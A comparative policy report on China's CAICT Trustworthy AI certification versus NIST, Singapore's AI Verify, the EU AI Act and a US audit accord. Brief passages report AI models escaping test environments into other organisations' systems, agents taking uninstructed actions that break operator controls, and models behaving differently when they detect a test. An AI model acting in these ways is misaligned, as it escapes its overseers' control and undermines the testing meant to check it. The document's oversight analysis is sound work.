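# China's CAICT Trustworthy AI Certification Compared with NIST, the EU AI Act, AI Verify and the AI Safety Institutes

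## What does a CAICT Trustworthy AI certificate attest?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Since 2021 it has run a programme called Trustworthy AI (可信AI), in which it tests AI products and models that companies submit and gives those that pass a certificate, often with a grade. In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and Singapore offers a testing toolkit, AI Verify. The European Union's AI Act subjects some systems to compulsory procedures, while government institutes in Britain and the United States test the most capable models themselves. To compare these approaches, we need to know whether each is compulsory, how independent the assessor is, and what the assessor looks for.

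### Testing, certification and accreditation

The terms used to describe certification come from product regulation. *China's Certification System for ICT Equipment* (Ling, 2018), a CAICT training course, defines conformity assessment as any activity that establishes, directly or indirectly, that a product, process or service meets the relevant standards and requirements. It is called self-assessment when the supplier assesses its own product, and third-party assessment when the work is done by a body that neither supplies nor buys the product.

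Testing also differs from certification. A laboratory tests a face recognition system when it measures and reports how often the system accepts a photograph in place of a live face. A third party certifies the system when it formally declares that this rate meets a stated requirement. An authorised body accredits a laboratory or certifier by examining it and recognising it as competent and impartial. Accreditation covers a defined scope, so a laboratory can be accredited to test phones but not language models.

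### CAICT and the industry alliance

CAICT dates from 1957 and runs its testing and certification business under the brand name China Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL), according to the Car Connectivity Consortium's profile *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. It was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) lists standards and technical trials among its work for industry. CAICT is close to its ministry, MIIT. Its experts contribute to legislation and often publish articles setting out MIIT's perspective, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 report on Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes.

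CAICT's partner in the evaluations is China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body. Institutions under four central government bodies, including MIIT, founded it in October 2017, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021). Of the 567 members Luong and Arnold could identify, 511 were companies, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the top membership tier. The state also distributed funding through the alliance. iDeepWise, the company that won the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

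CAICT leads this alliance, so the two are hard to treat as separate organisations. By February 2026 the AIIA had 1,439 members and 45 working groups, and it had issued 58 technical specifications in the previous year, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

### From white paper to first certificates

CAICT had evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018. It launched the first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021 with a call for Chinese companies to submit products, as MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) recounts. The theory came three months later, in CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD. It sets out five characteristics of trustworthiness.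 In a later CAICT presentation, Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, attached kinds of test to them:

| Characteristic | Test or review |
| --- | --- |
| Reliable and controllable | Security and robustness testing |
| Transparent and explainable | Reproducibility testing |
| Data protection | Compliance review of how the developer collects, uses and stores data |
| Clear responsibility | Traceability testing |
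| Diverse and inclusive | Fairness testing |

MacroPolo found that the five characteristics almost exactly matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte and were close to the OECD's definition, so little about them is unique to China. CAICT stood out for how quickly it moved from principles to tests.

The first certificates went to facial recognition systems in November 2021, according to *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022). Facial recognition was a sensible place to start because the public was already worried about leaked face data and discrimination. CAICT had also gathered companies into a Trusted Face Application Protection Plan, which combined standards and testing with self-regulation and had a claimed 100 members by January 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group*. In March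 2022 CAICT added a data compliance assessment for mobile apps that use facial recognition. Developers "can apply" for it, according to Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022).

### How an evaluation runs

CAICT now runs many evaluations, some under the Trustworthy AI name and some under the CTTL brand, and they follow much the same process.

A CAICT assessment starts with a standard. In 2025, a joint working group of the China Communications Standards Association and the China Advertising Association wrote T/CCSA 737-2025, a standard for AI platforms that handle marketing and customer service. A CAICT laboratory then announced a "first batch" of assessments against it and invited companies to register by 30 June 2026. According to the announcement, testers will examine the platform's architecture and service processes, intelligent functions, recommendations and marketing guidance,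 contact centre functions, interfaces, and data security.

Another CAICT evaluation, of agent skills, shows more clearly what happens after registration. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, and a skill is a packaged ability that it can use. CAICT opened the first batch of this evaluation on 21 April 2026. It planned document reviews, technical tests and an expert review for May and June, and results at an industry conference in July, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch of credible* (2026).

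The process ends with a grade and a certificate. In March 2026 a subsidiary of the telecommunications operator China Unicom received a certificate for version 2.0 of its Yuanjing platform, which businesses use to train and run large models. Cui (2026) reports in *联通“元景MaaS平台”获“先进级”认证* (roughly, "Unicom's Yuanjing platform obtains 'advanced' certification") that the platform reached "advanced", the highest level of maturity. Other evaluations use other scales. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has a "Level 4+" for its multimodal model, which handles images, sound and video as well as text. Readers therefore can't rank two products by their CAICT grades without looking up both standards.

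### Capability or safety?

The certificates mostly attest that a product works well. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* sorts the 2021 evaluations into three categories. Two, "product service testing" and "application maturity", seem to have mainly measured usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The third, "trustworthiness risk evaluation", dealt largely with content governance, but its public descriptions did not make clear which content. The report concludes that the programme had "limited relevance to safety".

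SenseTime's *A First in China* announces the company's rating in a CAICT evaluation but names no safety test, though the company had every reason to mention one if the evaluation included it. CAICT launched the evaluation in January 2025, with four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing) and more than 30 capability indicators. SenseTime reports strong results in combining and converting between media, in coverage of industries and in ease of use. The "specialised testing" module might include a safety test that the announcement doesn't mention. The announcement also doesn't state which version CAICT tested. It describes the features of SenseNova V6, released that April, but reports the rating for the "SenseNova Unified Large Model".

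A top grade of this kind also doesn't show that a model is reliable. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, gives results from the academy's own tests for hallucination, the production of false or unfounded output. Multimodal models hallucinated in more than 30 percent of outputs and language models in more than 10 percent. CAICT calls the problem fairly serious in all current large models, which would include those with its best grades.

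China Unicom's certificate has a similar gap. Cui writes that the result verified the platform's maturity and security, but the six dimensions evaluated were data development, model management, training, inference, application development and service management. None of these is specifically about security, though some may well include security checks.

The agent skills evaluation comes closer to safety. Its 15 indicators and more than 70 items fall under three headings, as GMT8 Press lists them:

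- "Trustworthy execution" concerns whether a skill does its job, gives reproducible results and has a standard interface.
- "Controllable invocation" concerns whether the operator can meter, change and stop the service.
- "Reliable compliance" takes in access rules, identity permissions, audits and security requirements.

The second and third headings are important for an agent that can act on a company's systems, and a buyer would want to know the results, but they cover the concerns of an IT department. Nothing in the list covers whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. CAICT examines model safety more directly in its AI Safety Benchmark and its tests of coding models, but a company can hold a certificate for multimodal capability without its models being tested in either way.

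A typical certificate covers less than the name "Trustworthy AI" suggests. The white paper's five characteristics are the programme's goals, but the content of each certificate depends on the standard behind it. Some of those standards contain very little on fairness or explainability.

### A voluntary certificate beside compulsory filing

Nothing in the published accounts of Chinese AI law points to a duty to hold a CAICT certificate. Companies register because they choose to.

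A different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, administers the compulsory rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the main instrument, an algorithm registry. Developers whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file information on how they trained and deployed those algorithms, including the datasets, and must complete a security self-assessment. The registry began with recommendation algorithms in 2021, and regulators then extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. In its 2026 report, CAICT likewise tells companies to complete a security assessment and filing before they launch a generative AI service, and it mentions no obligation to obtain a CAICT certificate.

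Since 1 November 2025, a national standard has specified what such an assessment should cover. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025) lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31. The reference method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and beliefs, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive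 question.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, but this one was written to support filing and registration, which gives it far more force than an ordinary recommendation. It is also intended as a reference for third-party evaluators, so CAICT could test against it. However, CAICT is not listed among the roughly forty organisations that drafted it, which include Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a state certification centre. China's compulsory content checks and CAICT's certificates have largely developed separately.

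*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that several experts saw commercial incentives as an important reason companies take part, because a good score shows potential customers the quality of a product. The uptake fits that explanation. In 2021 a laboratory within CAICT tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies, and by March 2024 CAICT had evaluated over 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. CAICT also promotes its customer service evaluation to buyers, mentioning product selection and project acceptance. SenseTime used its result for publicity, with a headline announcing that it came first.

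CAICT certification is voluntary in law, but it would be close to compulsory in some markets if large state-owned buyers required a certificate in their tenders or gave points for one. That is plausible because China has so many state-owned buyers, though there is no public count of such tenders.

### How independent is CAICT?

CAICT is a third party by the textbook definition because it doesn't supply the products it tests. This makes its certificates stronger evidence than a company's own claims, though CAICT is less independent of the industry as a whole.

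Companies that are tested also help write the standards. More than 60 organisations drafted the multimodal standard that CAICT used to grade SenseTime. Baidu and Huawei were members of the AIIA, which CAICT leads, and both have had models evaluated. In its 2026 safety governance report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Unicom, among others, for guidance and support. China Unicom's platform received its certificate two months later. Industry experts write technical standards nearly everywhere because they know the products, but their involvement makes it less likely that a standard will include a test that most of its drafters would fail.

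Pressure also comes from the ministry's side. At the AIIA's meeting in February 2026, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, set out the alliance's priorities for the year. According to SESEC, these included a national testing and validation platform and more support for Chinese companies expanding abroad, so the head of the testing body was also promoting the industry it tests.

CAICT's call for customer service platforms mentions no fee, and there appears to be no public price list for its AI evaluations. Its device laboratory does charge. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Contact Information* for that laboratory states that clients who cancel midway must pay for the completed tests before they get their samples back. CAICT may also charge applicants for AI evaluations. Having applicants pay their assessor is common in certification and is a familiar conflict of interest.

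Information about failures is just as hard to find. CAICT and the companies announce passes and high grades, and the published totals include the number of products tested but not the number that fell short. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an "advanced" grade is unusual or typical.

It also remains unclear whether the document is accredited certification under Chinese law. CAICT's laboratories do hold accreditations. CAICT's *5G network management software system evaluation service* cites both CNAS status, from China's national accreditation service, and CMA, a Chinese qualification for testing bodies. In test reports quoted by the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, CTTL described itself as accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. But those reports supported approvals of communications equipment, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers competence in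 testing, not authority to certify. The headline of Cui's article uses the term "certification" (认证), while the text refers to an "inspection certificate" (检验证书) issued against a standard whose number begins with the laboratory's own initials. The second term seems safer, because it describes a formal record of a third party's graded test result.

### Technical progress or rent seeking

When the first certificates appeared, Sheehan thought that certification might speed up work on interpretability, the effort to understand how a model reaches its outputs, if it was technically rigorous enough. He thought it might instead become "a form of bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an official body collects money or influence from companies and gives little of value in return. He suggested watching whether MIIT's leadership would issue its own policy documents on trustworthy AI.

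The ministry has since moved some way in that direction. According to CAICT's 2026 report, MIIT's AI standardisation committee released a guide to AI safety governance standards in July 2025, and MIIT and other departments released draft measures on AI ethics in August. As CAICT describes them, neither gives the certificate legal force.

The first forecast has little support on interpretability, and there is no sign that these certificates drove whatever progress the field has made. The tests have become more detailed, as the 70-odd items for agent skills suggest. But CAICT itself writes in 2026 that models are becoming more of a "black box" and that explainable AI has yet to move from the laboratory into wide use. It also concedes that the industry has no agreed methods for safety testing, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare.

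The evidence for rent seeking is suggestive but incomplete. New evaluations keep appearing for ever narrower products, companies that pass use them in their marketing, and the body that runs them gains influence over a growing alliance. But a buyer who can't test a customer service platform learns something from a competent laboratory's grade, and companies are free not to take part. Data on fees and failure rates would do much to settle the question, but CAICT has published neither.

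## What do NIST and Singapore's AI Verify offer instead of a certificate?

NIST and Singapore's AI Verify both help organisations assess their own AI systems, but neither issues a certificate. NIST publishes a method for managing risk, while AI Verify adds software tests and a standard report. Because both rely on self-assessment, customers have to trust the company that did the work. In September 2026, six American AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, but nobody has decided who may serve as an auditor.

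### How the NIST framework works

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it with advice from companies and the public.

The core of the framework is four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants to use a model to read X-rays might apply them as follows:

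- To govern, the hospital decides who answers for the model, trains those people and writes down its rules for handling AI risk.
- To map, it works out where doctors will use the model, how much they will rely on it and whom a mistake could hurt.
- To measure, it tests the model, perhaps by counting the fractures it misses in different groups of patients.
- To manage, it acts on what it found by fixing the model, restricting its use or dropping it.

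The Govern function applies to all of an organisation's AI work, while the other functions can apply to a single system at a particular stage. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories that describe results, such as having trained staff with clear responsibility for AI risk.

NIST's framework has no pass mark. QualityLogic, a software testing company, points out that NIST doesn't prescribe tests, thresholds or documents, because no single set of requirements would suit a diagnostic model, a fraud detector and a benefits chatbot. A hospital using a diagnostic model therefore decides for itself how many missed fractures are too many, and NIST sends no assessor to check. Two hospitals could follow the framework faithfully and accept very different error rates. A company that says it "follows NIST" has shown at most that it has thought about its risks in an orderly way.

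Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST said in August 2026 that it was revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It isn't clear how much the changes will affect fairness, one of the framework's main headings.

NIST has extended the framework with profiles, which apply it to particular technologies or sectors. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

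### Is CAICT China's NIST?

NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and they overlap heavily with the five in CAICT's white paper:

| NIST | Closest match in CAICT's list |
| --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | Reliable and controllable |
| Safe | Reliable and controllable |
| Secure and resilient | Reliable and controllable |
| Accountable and transparent | Clear responsibility; transparent and explainable |
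| Explainable and interpretable | Transparent and explainable |
| Privacy-enhanced | Data protection |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diverse and inclusive |

NIST differs from CAICT mainly in treating reliability, safety and security separately, while CAICT puts them under one heading. A model can be reliable without being safe, for instance if it gives dependable instructions for making a poison. An evaluator using CAICT's list could therefore count a product as "reliable and controllable" because it performs consistently, without checking what harm it could do.

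In January 2022, Biometric Update's *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI* called CAICT "a rough equivalent" of NIST. The comparison is fair with regard to their principles, and both bodies also work on technical standards. But companies that use the NIST framework assess themselves and can keep the results private. To get CAICT's certification, a company submits its product to a laboratory and receives a grade it can advertise.

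NIST and CAICT also have different roles in conformity assessment. NIST accredits laboratories through a dedicated programme. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page updated in September 2026, lists this programme among the agency's services. CAICT runs laboratories that need accreditation from another body.

NIST does test some AI itself, and it is moving closer to CAICT in this respect. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST also houses CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models.

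NIST's advice to the developers of those models is still voluntary. In October 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's controls. One practice is to notify the government.

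### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is more concrete than the NIST framework. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission announced it in May 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a voluntary self-assessment that combines process checks with technical tests.

The process checks are a long questionnaire built on 11 principles, including transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance and human oversight. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides each principle into outcomes, processes and evidence. Under fairness, for example, a bank might aim for a lending model that doesn't disadvantage applicants because of their sex. It would then describe how it checks for this and name the document that records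 the check.

The technical tests depend on the kind of system. In its primer, the AI Verify Foundation (2024) offers three tests for traditional models, such as a model that scores loan applications. For applications built on large language models, it offers safety and capability benchmarks and automated red-teaming, in which software sends the application many hostile or tricky prompts to provoke bad outputs.

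The company runs all of this itself and generates a summary report. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the report shows how far the company's practices align with the testing framework, and the company can use it to find weaknesses and build trust with customers. The report contains no pass or fail grade, and the software runs on the company's own systems, so no model or data has to leave them, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in a guide to the toolkit.

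The Future of Privacy Forum writes that AI Verify lets companies demonstrate responsible practice "objectively and verifiably". This is truer of the technical tests than of the questionnaire. Another tester with the same model and data could rerun a technical test and compare the results, but the questionnaire relies on the company's own account of what it does. A customer who receives only the summary report can't verify the test results or the questionnaire answers.

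A crosswalk, or matching table, from NIST (2023) lists the AI Verify checks that correspond to each part of the NIST framework. For instance, NIST wants an organisation's policies on AI risk to be in place, transparent and effective, and the table matches this to checks under nine headings. NIST (2025) later published a similar table for the generative AI profile. A company that has completed one scheme can therefore reuse much of its paperwork for the other, although both are still self-assessments rather than independent assessments.

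Singapore has also tried third-party testing. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms, to learn how to do such tests rather than to certify products. The testers had to work out which risks mattered for each application, and they could not count on finding suitable test data. They also found that checking final answers was sometimes not enough, so they had to test the steps inside the application.

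### The White House accord

The United States turned to outside auditors in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what each company should have:

- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment
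- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. Even so, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

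According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

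These dates are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor's job is also vague. The accord calls for someone to assess whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could monitor model safety by testing models, without looking at how the company makes decisions about them.

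Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

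Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring it business. But her description of the gap fits the reported terms, which call for an "independent" auditor without defining the word.

A defender of the accord could reply that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that writing detailed rules too early might do more harm than good. This is reasonable for testing methods, which change quickly. It is much weaker for auditor independence, because the companies would be writing the rules for their own auditors and could already borrow rules from financial auditing.

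### What a credible audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed detailed criteria eight months before the accord. It defines an audit as a third party verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in demand for audits.

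On independence, they propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting. Staff should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. An audit firm should avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other professions set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

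The fee must not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it. They suggest research into other arrangements, such as having insurers or a regulator pay the auditor. The accord lets companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues most want to replace.

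How much an audit can show also depends on access. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | A partial view of how models work inside, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
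| 3 | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. The accord doesn't specify a level, so either a few weeks of queries or months of interviews and records could satisfy it.

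They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes significantly, because a new tool or a relaxed filter can make an old result misleading within days. CAICT's certificates have the same problem. China Unicom's certificate names version 2.0 of its platform, but a buyer may well be using a later version.

### Does CAICT already do this?

Brundage and colleagues describe China as lagging on third-party assessment, and they know of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. They also observe that the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, are all in the United States and Britain. CAICT's certification work in China doesn't contradict this, because the observation covers only those eight members and not all specialised auditors.

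CAICT is better evidence against the broader picture of China, since it has done a lot of third-party assessment, covering dozens of models. But little of it would count as auditing under these criteria. A CAICT certificate covers a product, not how the company makes safety decisions. CAICT reviews documents in its agent skills evaluation, so it may see some non-public material, but nothing in its published procedures suggests that it conducts the staff interviews or examines the internal records that a level 2 audit requires.

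CAICT's independence is also doubtful by these criteria. Brundage and colleagues accept that government bodies can be auditors, so CAICT's link to a ministry doesn't rule it out. However, they want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence, and CAICT doesn't meet that standard because it has ties to the companies it tests. The auditors hired under the accord could have equally serious conflicts. CAICT at least starts from a written standard, which the accord has not yet given its auditors.

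## How does EU conformity assessment differ from CAICT certification?

The EU's AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk AI systems but lets most companies do the assessment themselves. CAICT certification is voluntary, but an outside tester evaluates every applicant. The EU requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 because neither the technical standards nor the assessors were ready.

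### What a company has to show

The duty to have a high-risk system assessed falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can serve a purpose on the Act's list, which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. A system on the Act's list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

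Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must show that it meets a set of requirements, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns into a series of questions. The provider has to:

- manage the system's risks
- train and test it on suitable data
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- make sure that people can oversee it
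- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that signing makes the provider legally responsible for the claim of conformity. A company that follows the NIST framework also assesses itself but signs no such declaration.

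A provider can't lawfully sell a system that fails its conformity assessment. Authorities can fine the provider and order it to withdraw or recall a system already on the market. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises some systems directly, can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while an infringement continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

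### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 of the Act sets out two routes for stand-alone systems. Under one, internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) gives the procedure in only three sentences. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It also checks that it develops and monitors the system as the documentation describes.

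On the other route, a notified body does the assessment. This is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under EU law. The route depends mainly on what the system is for, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains:

| System | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Recruitment, education, credit and most other stand-alone uses | The provider |
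| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| Products already under EU safety law | Whoever that law requires |

Recruitment software therefore needs no outside assessor, however many applicants it rejects. The Commission can move such systems to the notified body route without a new law, but it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

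Jacobs and colleagues think internal control is too weak for systems that keep learning or whose workings are hard to inspect. Such a system may get worse after its assessment, for instance when its own outputs feed back into its data and make it more biased. Internal control requires only a single check, but they argue that an assessor should examine how the company handles changes and reassess the system repeatedly. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which would probably have more work if more systems needed outside assessment, but their argument is sound. It also applies to CAICT, because the published accounts of its evaluations describe no steps after the certificate is issued.

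Makers of products such as medical devices and lifts follow their existing procedure, with the AI requirements added. Under the original Act, this could leave the maker's quality management system unaudited. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would add the audit but drop the examination of the AI system itself. The final text requires both, but it doesn't close another gap they identified. Most medical devices made for a single patient need no third-party check even when they carry a high risk, so the AI inside them doesn't count as high-risk under the Act.

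### A facial recognition system on both routes

CAICT gave its first certificates to facial recognition systems. Biometrics, which includes software that picks out banned supporters from the crowd at a football stadium, is also the only stand-alone category in which the EU can require a notified body. But the Act exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks. Some of the products CAICT certifies may well be of this kind, and they would need no assessment in the EU.

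The stadium system's assessment route depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a product following them meets the requirements they cover. If such standards covered all the requirements and the company had applied them in full, the company could carry out the assessment itself.

Only EN 18286, on quality management, seems to have got this far. It has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EVS, the Estonian standards body, explains that it mainly supports Article 17, which deals with how a provider runs its organisation. The stadium company's route depends instead on the requirements on data, accuracy, oversight and so on. If the rules applied today, the company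 would have to go to a notified body.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out what happens next:

1. The company submits its documentation and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body.
2. The notified body examines the quality management system, including how the company designs and tests its software.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where this is relevant. It could check, for example, whether the company had tested the software on faces like those in the crowd.
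4. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it runs its own. It can demand access to the model and its parameters only when everything else has proved insufficient.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company has to retrain the system before it can reapply.

The certificate lasts at most four years, and the company can renew it after a reassessment. The notified body carries out periodic audits, and the company must give the auditors access to its premises. The company must also report any change that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

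If the buyer is a police force or an immigration authority, a public regulator replaces the notified body, so the EU assessor is part of the state, as CAICT is.

In China, the company would not need CAICT certification. If it applied, CAICT would test the product against a technical standard, and the programme's stated aims suggest that the tests would cover security, robustness and perhaps fairness. This direct testing is an advantage because a notified body may accept the company's own test results. CAICT might therefore learn more about how often the software accepts a printed photograph as a real face. The notified body would probably learn more about where the training faces came from and whether a steward can overrule a false match.

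CAICT often awards a grade, which helps buyers compare products, whereas an EU assessment only establishes whether a system conforms. Buyers can see who did the EU assessment because a notified body's identification number follows the CE marking. If there is no number, the company assessed itself.

Failure would have much more serious consequences for the company in Europe. A notified body must report a refusal to its national authority and to the other notified bodies, so the company can't apply to another one without the refusal being known. A company that fails a CAICT evaluation can't advertise the certification, but it can go on selling its product. The public may not hear of the failure in either case, since the Act doesn't require notified bodies to publish refusals.

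A Chinese company couldn't use its CAICT certificate to enter the EU market. The EU AI Act allows foreign assessors to serve as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same standards as EU assessors or equivalent ones.

### Independence and fees

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and they can't sell advice that would compromise their judgement. The national authority that designates a notified body also monitors it and can withdraw its designation. The Commission can step in if the authority fails to act.

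CAICT would struggle to meet these rules because of its ties to the companies it tests. Its standards work would be less of a problem, because the Act expects notified bodies to take part in standardisation or at least keep up with it.

The rules don't stop applicants from paying their assessor. A company can choose any notified body, so one with a reputation for leniency might attract more business. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a brochure from the British standards and certification company, shows what this might cost:

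| Item | Standard fee |
| --- | --- |
| Application, non-refundable | From €6,535 |
| Assessment of the quality management system | €2,390 a day |
| Assessment of documentation, data and models | €4,356 a day, for at least three days |
| Annual management | From €2,720 |

A company that needed five days for its quality management system and three for everything else would pay BSI about €32,000, plus the annual fee. Smaller companies get discounts of 10 to 20 percent. That price is a small fraction of the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic audit of a frontier developer, so buyers shouldn't expect the same depth. Unlike CAICT, BSI has published its prices.

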